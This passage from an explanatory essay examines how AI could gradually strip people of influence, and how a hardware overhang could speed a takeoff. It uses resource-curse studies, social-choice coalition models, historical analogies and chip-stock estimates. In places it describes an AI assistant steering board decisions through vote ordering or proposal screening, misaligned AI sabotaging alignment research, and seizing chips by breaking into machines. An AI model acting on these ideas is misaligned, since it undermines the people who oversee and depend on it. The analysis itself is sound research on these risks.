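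They also suggest tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If other governments came to depend on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil, they would need their citizens' work much less.

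Money is only the first of the two reasons. Democracies treat retired people well because they vote, even though they pay little tax on wages. Oil states also differ from one another. Oman's rulers spent heavily on public services, while Equatorial Guinea's kept most of the money. The curse is therefore a pressure on governments, and how far they give in to it depends on what else they have to fear from their citizens.

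Automating the army and police would reduce rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police who would obey them, and in a revolution those people can change sides. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security services to make revolt much harder. Protesters could still fill the streets, but they could no longer hope that the police would refuse to act.

People could gradually lose control of the law. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If the systems write laws too long and intricate for anyone to follow unaided, citizens and judges will need AI to use them. Parliament would still vote on each bill, but its members would have little basis for rejecting one.

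### Culture

The argument about culture depends less on money. Until now, people have made, chosen and passed on nearly all ideas, stories and customs. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out, so most cultures stayed within limits people could live with. If AI systems make most of what people read and watch, and also talk mostly to one another, ideas that harm people can spread without weakening the systems that produce them.

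Companies already compete for attention, so this is also a case of the fourth claim. An AI system that learns what keeps each person watching will hold their attention better than a human editor, whether or not the person benefits. It could also change what people want from the other systems. Voters who come to see human judgment as slow and unreliable may support handing more decisions to AI, and customers who prefer AI companions will reward the firms that sell them.

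### Why repairing one system can strain another

When one system is in trouble, people usually turn to another for help. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money they used to earn, and the state would no longer depend on their work. Anyone who controlled the government would control nearly everyone's livelihood, so keeping the government accountable would matter more. Voters could try to hold it accountable, but they would be relying on news and advice that AI systems increasingly produced.

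Economic, political and cultural systems can also damage one another directly. A rich AI company can lobby for weaker rules, earn more under those rules and spend some of the gain on persuading the public. A plan that only protects wages may therefore leave people worse protected overall if it assumes that politics and culture will keep working well.

The drift need not happen, since the same links could also let the systems repair one another. A well-run state, for example, can break up monopolies and fund independent media. Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who modelled the feedback loops in AI progress, asked why three systems that start out in reasonable shape would not keep one another that way. The fifth claim shows that failure can spread from one system to another, but not that it spreads more easily than success.

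### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of influence but may live well, perhaps much better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, because AI-run firms and states outbid them for land and energy or leave them without protection.

People can keep getting richer for a long time while losing control of the economy. If the world economy grows a hundredfold and people's share of it falls from all to 5%, they have five times as much as before but no longer control where the other 95% goes. If that part of the economy then needed the land their food grows on, they might have no way to keep it.

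Even relative disempowerment could be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people permanently disempowered only when they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, people who leave nearly every decision to AI are not permanently disempowered if they could dismiss the systems within a year, but people in a country that keeps its parliament may be if the country can no longer run its power grid or courts without AI. The paper does not specify how influence is shared among people, which matters a great deal if a small group keeps all of it.

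### Measuring the loss with coalitions

These arguments are hard to test without some measure of who decides. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who settle a choice whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a decisive coalition with only one member a dictator.

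Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose influence. People can drop out of decisions, AI systems can join the deciding group, or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide.

On a board of five that decides by simple majority, any three members can pass a motion, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

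| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The composition of a minimal coalition reveals the change early, but its size does not, because it is always three. With two AI members, people still hold a majority of seats, but they can act without AI support only if all three of them agree. With three AI members, people can no longer pass anything by themselves.

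The table treats the AI members as independent. If they are copies of one model and always vote together, people lose influence sooner. Two copies need only one human vote to win, while the three people must all agree. Three copies decide every vote, so the board in effect has only one voter who matters. This is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

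A board can also reach that state by shrinking. If the company cuts the board from five seats to three and then to one, with AI doing the rest of the work, the minimal coalition falls from three people to two and then to one. The last member, a human, then decides everything. The end state therefore indicates that power is concentrated, but only the composition of the coalition shows whether a person or an AI system holds it.

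Control of the agenda needs no seats at all. Suppose all five members are human and must choose between plans A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C. Another two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI assistant that sets the order of votes can get any result it likes:

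- A against B first, then the winner against C: C wins.
- B against C first, then the winner against A: A wins.
- A against C first, then the winner against B: B wins.

An assistant that sets the order of votes can choose the plan even though a human majority wins every vote, but only if the members' preferences form a cycle and nobody challenges the order. An assistant that screens proposals has more reliable control, because a plan it leaves out cannot win however many members would have liked it. If the screening system counts as a participant, every minimal winning coalition now has four members, three people and the AI. An audit that counted only votes would not detect either form of control.

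In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. These trends can be ambiguous. Doctors at a hospital might override its AI less each year because they have stopped evaluating its advice, or because the advice has improved. To find out which, the hospital could insert some bad recommendations and see whether the doctors catch them.

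Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. A rule that every winning majority on the board must include a person would stop the all-AI coalition from winning votes. It would not affect screening, and it would not help if the required person always agreed. The model can show who is able to decide, but not whether the decisions are good for people.

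### Why people might not be able to take control back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to reverse. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected organisations would be expensive and complicated. Only the first reason assumes that the systems are able and willing to refuse, so the other two would apply even to obedient AI.

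An economic model summarised by MIT shows how skills might disappear. People who work things out for themselves also add to what everyone knows. Accurate advice from AI agents gives them less reason to make the effort, so each person may benefit while shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and shared knowledge has a tipping point. Better AI could therefore make recovery harder even when its advice is sound.

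*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar loss inside governments. Each crisis pulls analysts and money away from long-term work, until rebuilding that expertise costs more than institutions are willing to spend. In the simulation, human capacity can no longer recover after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, or after 25 to 35 years with ways to contest AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems. Safeguards that themselves need skilled people may therefore only delay the decline. The timescales follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts.

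### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson accepts that competition could weaken most people's influence. But he argues that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI (here, AI that does not do what its users want) or end with a few people holding power over everyone else.

He first argues that wealth would stay in human hands, though it might become extremely concentrated. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, it would be cheap to run more copies, and competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of the computing power. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%.

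People with money would therefore decide which culture found an audience, even if AI made all of it. Presidents and heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers and could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. There might be only a few dozen such people, in a few countries and companies, and Davidson doubts that competition would stop them from coordinating to save themselves. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people often govern badly.

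Loss of control without a takeover is most distinctive as a scenario when AI is partially misaligned, meaning that it serves people poorly but does not seek power. Davidson suspects that this state would not last, because the gradual process would take years, during which society could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. Those systems would probably help if they were reasonably well aligned. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

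In rough notes, Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though technical alignment has been solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He tried to construct the best case against his view, imagining about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. He found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but still not very likely.

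### The authors' replies

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that the argument does not need misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it does if the word means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Davidson, however, said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even if AI were aligned only in the first, weaker sense.

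The authors respond that loyal AI representatives may not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One of them gave the example of small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Smarter diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also compete to make threats they could not take back, or refuse a deal for fear of losing power under it later. The author was not certain which would happen, and saw the central question as whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent.

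Another reply was that leaders might understand the danger and accept it anyway. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it likes afterward, and others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson answered that a leader with well-aligned AI could hand over control to a system that kept serving human interests. The author responded that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition could keep people from using a solution they already had.

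Kulveit questioned whether the people at the top of large institutions, including states, really control them. The person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than it serves them. Officials in modern Britain, for example, do much in the monarch's name that the monarch does not choose. An AI system that serves a government as an institution might leave no person with real power. One that obeyed the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and much of the state would resist it. Davidson asked why officials would not notice that they were losing power and change the system's goals, or why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's duty to protect its people. Kulveit and his co-authors have not described in detail how this would go wrong, which leaves a gap in their case that everyone would lose power.

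Their point about property is stronger. Shares and savings have value only while a state enforces ownership. Davidson objected that this is already true, but a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, unlike someone who lives entirely on investments. Rules on who may buy shares in private companies could also shut most people out of the largest gains. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate economic power among those allowed to invest.

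Kulveit also rejected the idea that whoever has the money controls the culture. He argued that culture shapes what people want to buy, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some of the richest people in the world. On this view, AI could change its owners' preferences while they kept paying for it.

Davidson's objection is strongest against the sixth claim, that humanity as a whole would lose power. The paper shows ways this could happen without AI that seeks power, but not that it is likely when AI reliably serves its owners. The objection is much weaker against the earlier claims. Almost everything Davidson says is compatible with a world in which a few thousand owners keep control and eight billion people lose theirs, and he accepts that market competition could produce such a world without anyone planning a coup.

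### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual accounts leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He argues that both Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback loops that make the danger worse. People in these accounts watch their influence shrink without organising much opposition.

Jedlička expects several things to counteract this. People often act on what they believe a technology will do before it does it, and shared beliefs can lead them to form parties, strike or commit sabotage. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces may organise better than those workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. People may also resist a technology because it seems to restrict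 their freedom. But others will depend on AI for their income or grow attached to it, so Jedlička imagines a conflict between AI's supporters and opponents that either side could win.

Jedlička also doubts that loss of influence would proceed at a similar pace everywhere, which a "global and permanent" outcome seems to require, because countries differ. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both AI companies and public debate. Competition could still spread the change across borders if countries that restrained AI fell behind militarily, but this would have to be argued for each case.

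Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI before that AI arrives. Such a break could stop AI development or change who controls it. If enough people believed a forecast of disempowerment and acted on it, they might even prevent the disempowerment.

A simple calculation shows how much leaving out resistance can matter. Suppose human influence starts at 100% and institutions remove a tenth of what remains each year. After 20 years, 12% is left. If public pressure also restores 5% of the lost influence each year, 36% is left after 20 years, and influence eventually settles at one third. But resistance may itself need influence, such as jobs to strike from or officials who will listen. If the amount restored also shrinks in proportion to people's remaining influence, 21% is left after 20 years, and the decline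 continues towards zero.

Resistance would refute the gradual account only if it succeeded before people became less necessary or stayed effective as that happened. Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect it to fail, since strikes lose force when AI does the work and revolts lose force when AI does the policing. Machine-breaking was often short-lived even when employers still needed workers. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early conflict but does not show that people would win it.

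He acknowledges that defeated uprisings can strengthen the order they attack, and that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest breaks out. He also says that his framework is not a complete predictive model. His criticism applies most strongly to accounts of a smooth, uncontested decline and to simulations like Sahoo's in which resistance has no way to grow as conditions worsen. It does not rule out a loss of control after years of open conflict, which would have gradual causes but would hardly go unnoticed.

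## What historical cases show about industrial surges and lost political power

No society has yet gone through an intelligence explosion or stopped needing its people's work, so history can inform the two pathways only by analogy. Wars show how fast factories can expand when money is hardly a constraint. Oil states come closest to having governments that can fund themselves without relying on their citizens. European monarchs are a common example of rulers who kept their titles after losing their power.

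### Wartime factories and robot production

The slower-starting form of the fast pathway depends on building factories, and eventually on robots to staff them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared annual growth in the output of six products before and after war sharply raised demand for them.

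| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Speed-up (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
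| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take their range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones. Rubber may be a better match for humanoid robots than its exclusion suggests, since both industries started from very little. The world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. But even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build its rubber industry.

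Output of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold a year, so output would double every five to eight months.

Building new factories would cause the first delay. Chinese firms can build one in six to nine months at best, though they usually take ten to twelve, and most Western countries need two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. American firms could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. The next constraint would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025.

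If demand surged at the end of 2027 and production grew at wartime rates, output would reach 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. After accounting for constraints on factories and gears, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making ten million a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. If output then kept doubling every ten months, manufacturers would need a little over five more years to build a billion robots, which is still fewer than the number of people who do physical work. This expansion would be extraordinarily fast for heavy industry, but it would take most of a decade, far too long to drive an intelligence explosion lasting months.

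These estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves. The estimates may also be too optimistic for chip factories, because chips have features measured in nanometres and need clean rooms, while reducers need only micrometre accuracy and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether war is too optimistic a comparison. Buyers of capable robots might spend far more than wartime governments did, but those governments could order carmakers to build tanks.

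### Sudden jumps in past technologies

An intelligence explosion on existing chips would show up as a sharp break in a trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for such breaks in 38 technological trends (37 by another count in the same post). The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured how many years early each new record came. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, and another five put at least one trend ten to a hundred years ahead.

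Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. The others include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials.

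About 32% of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. This figure overstates the rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose its trends partly for their chances of containing a jump. Grace treats it as an upper bound at best. In any one year, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a very large jump.

The Atlantic flight resembles a hardware overhang. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 an aircraft made the crossing about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, by watching rockets improve faster than aircraft. AI software could likewise improve for years without being able to replace a researcher, then cross that threshold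 when a large stock of chips was ready to run it. Forecasters would have some warning only if they were already measuring the right abilities.

A jump in one measure may have little practical effect. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 breaks each, including small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. The ability to do AI research is a broad measure of performance, so progress in it is probably smoother than progress on any single test.

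The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the apparent size of a technological jump depends on the assumed trend. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a curve towards a vertical asymptote in the late 1860s, the shape that growth models of an intelligence explosion can produce. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The accelerating trend ran into some limit before it reached the asymptote, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

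Neither of the survey's AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. Both are now old, and neither involved AI that could do AI research, so they are weak evidence of what would happen once AI could. More usefully, 15 of the survey's trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

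### Do governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need?

The account of gradual erosion relies on the idea that states respond to the people they depend on. Political scientists have tested a version of this idea on "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil. According to the theory, a ruler who can fund the state with oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax demand less say in government. The ruler can also buy support with public jobs and spend more on security forces.

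Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scored democracy in 113 states from 0 to 10, using data from 1971 to 1997, and tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which bring governments less money and employ more people, did not.

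Oil damaged democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score by 0.93 in a country of twenty million people with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 if the average income is $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Taxes seem to explain only part of this. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but including those taxes in the model shrank the oil effect by just 17%. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had produced revolts but little pressure for democracy.

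A larger difficulty is that oil states differ from other states in many ways. A country with a weak government and few other industries might become both dictatorial and dependent on oil, without the oil causing the dictatorship. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, so the model compares Kuwait with itself at other times instead of with Denmark. Ross reports in a footnote that when he tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

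Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the claim that resource wealth holds back democracy, mainly by comparing each country with itself over time. According to Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, the study used data going back to 1800, fixed effects for countries and years, and separate histories of 53 states that relied on natural resources. Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy, and judged that it had helped or made no difference in 45 of the 53 states.

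Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. This later effect held when they added country fixed effects and when they divided the periods at any year from 1982 to 1990. They also objected that the 53 histories had no control group. Many oil states had become more democratic, but states without oil had moved further toward democracy.

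Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and the choice of a break around 1980 came after other researchers had failed to find an effect over the whole period. But there is a good independent reason for the break, since the theory concerns money that reaches the government. *The Big Oil Change* gives qualified support to the gradual account, but it also suggests that the account requires AI profits to reach the government. If AI companies kept their profits and governments could not tax them, governments would still need revenue from citizens, though they might also become dependent on the companies. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* argues that poor data have kept much of this research from properly testing theories about where governments get their money.

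Studies within single countries give better evidence on cause. In Brazil, a fixed formula shares out royalties from offshore oil, so mayors have no control over how much their towns receive. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, followed 939 municipalities through four elections. They measured the strength of local institutions by how much tax a municipality collected relative to its economy in 2000. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties made the incumbent about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win re-election where institutions were one standard deviation weaker than average, but had no clear effect where they were one standard deviation stronger. Mayors in the municipalities with weaker institutions hired more staff and spent more on administration and campaigns.

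Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tested the citizens' side of the theory by randomly assigning property tax collection among 356 neighbourhoods in a large Congolese city. Tax collection raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised political participation by about 5 percentage points, as more residents attended government meetings or submitted evaluations of the government's work. Being asked for tax made people demand more of a voice, but this doesn't by itself show that the government served them better.

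The oil evidence supports the gradual account better for authoritarian countries than for established, rich democracies. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. There is much less evidence that a windfall causes an established, rich democracy to stop being one, and many readers would most want to know how AI might affect those countries.

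### How European monarchs lost power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power that outlasts real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from thirteenth-century customs offices. Kings then had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but the monarch now controls neither.

Another participant in the debate replied that this history was violent. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688 to a successor who accepted tighter limits. Americans fought a war over British taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. British monarchs gave up much of their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be systems seizing some countries by force while others surrendered, which is much closer to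 an ordinary takeover.

The order of events supports the critic's account of how the crown lost control, but Kulveit's point fits the later period better. The last British monarch to refuse a bill was Queen Anne in 1708, and Parliament took over further royal functions without having to win a new war each time. The monarchy also kept its palaces and ceremonies, so someone who looked only at these could have missed much of the change. Together, the two readings suggest that a few violent confrontations can settle where power lies, and that the remaining powers can then shift through custom.

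The monarchy shows that titles can survive a transfer of power, but it is also a poor test of whether people become powerless once others can do without their work. Medieval kings relied on nobles who had land and soldiers, and later kings needed Parliament to grant them taxes. They lost power to people they depended on. In the gradual account, people lose power because firms and states no longer depend on them.

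Culture may have played a part too. Kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire, and some came to agree that they should have less power. The critic accepted that AI-made culture might persuade people in the same way, but doubted that the comparison was close, because witty defenders of the aristocracy were scarce, whereas supporters of human control could use AI to make their case. Even with 1% of the funding, they might produce material about as engaging as their opponents'. This depends on people having some independent preference for such material, which Kulveit expects AI to change.

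### Institutions that still needed people

People staffed every institution in these cases. Oil rulers could do without much of their citizens' tax money, but they still needed soldiers, clerks and oil workers. The Brazilian mayors who benefited from royalties still had to win votes, and spent money to do so.

Iran shows that even an oil-rich government can depend on its workers and soldiers. Ross, citing the sociologist Theda Skocpol, notes that the Shah's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off a large part of the state's income, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would have faced neither problem. So if AI did nearly all the work, a government could probably ignore its people more than oil states can. The history of oil states can't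 show how much more, because no government has been in that position.

The more reassuring cases have the same limit. Norway already had capable public institutions when it found oil, and the Brazilian municipalities that resisted the resource curse already had stronger institutions than those that didn't. Those institutions consisted of auditors, judges and officials who could refuse an improper order, and who kept their jobs when the oil money arrived. These cases are a fair guide to the early years of AI adoption, while people still do most of that work, but a much weaker guide after AI has taken it over.

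## How much AI hardware exists and how much is spare

The size of a hardware overhang depends on how many AI chips are running and how many of them one developer could use. Companies rarely publish either number, but Epoch AI has estimated both well enough for a rough calculation.

### The stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips were not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

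Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many simple 8-bit calculations per second each is rated to do at peak. Google's seventh-generation TPU, the company's own AI chip, is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that actual performance can differ from these ratings. Most of its sales estimates could also be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

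You, Somala and Edelman count chips differently depending on the company (*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so they start from Broadcom's revenue and work out a price from production costs and profit margins. For Amazon, they start from two data centre campuses that serve Anthropic. These hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which they take to be about half of all those in use. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

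Errors in the weaker estimates would not change the total much, because Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of it. Doubling the Huawei figure for 2025, for example, would add only about half a million H100-equivalents. The total leaves out ordinary processors, such as those in laptops. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. If powerful AI could run well on ordinary computers, far more hardware would be available.

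### How fast the stock is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

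The total stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, chip companies would sell another 33 million, and the total stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year. The 2026 figures are extrapolations from the trend.

Measuring computing power alone understates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. Agents work through long documents, code and records of their own earlier steps, so their speed depends heavily on how fast chips can fetch data from memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li used an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

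Most AI hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including Chinese-made chips, at about 10%. An American developer or government would therefore have access to much more hardware than a Chinese one if either made a software breakthrough.

### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

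| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better-supported estimates because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, faster than its power capacity grew, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

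These estimates cover the hardware companies use, which differs greatly from what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs older products such as recommendation systems.

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the operating stock. The remaining chips run smaller companies' language models, image and video generators, scientific models, and social media recommendation systems.

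### The overhang sum

OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had taken over all the rest, its hardware would have grown by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 to 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10.

At its recent growth of four times a year, OpenAI would have reached the same amount of hardware in

ln 6.7 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.4 years to ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

Few of these chips are idle. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that users were competing for them. The chips are spare only in the sense that somebody could move them to a more valuable use. To get all of them, a developer would have to outbid every other customer, persuade a government to seize them, or break into the machines. Getting all of them is therefore unlikely, but it sets an upper limit on the jump from existing chips.

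Smaller transfers of hardware are easier. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving customers and research, including training. By cutting off its customers, it could have doubled its research hardware at once, which equals six months of growth at the ordinary rate of fourfold a year. If all five developers had pooled their hardware under OpenAI's control, it would have had 3.5 times as much, equal to about 11 months of growth. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone was equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's hardware at the end of 2025, or roughly two months of growth.

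The industry has already experienced jumps as large as any of these. OpenAI's hardware grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 without setting off an intelligence explosion. But that growth came before AI could do a researcher's whole job. A tenfold jump once AI can do so could have a larger effect, particularly if it happened in weeks and other institutions had no time to adjust.

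The potential for such a jump shrinks as leading developers take a larger share of the chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple their hardware every year, while the world total triples. They reach 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% within five. Taking over the rest would multiply their hardware by five at a 20% share, but would add only a quarter at an 80% share, equal to two months of growth at their earlier pace. By then, though, many more chips would be running the best AI.

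### How many AI workers the chips could run

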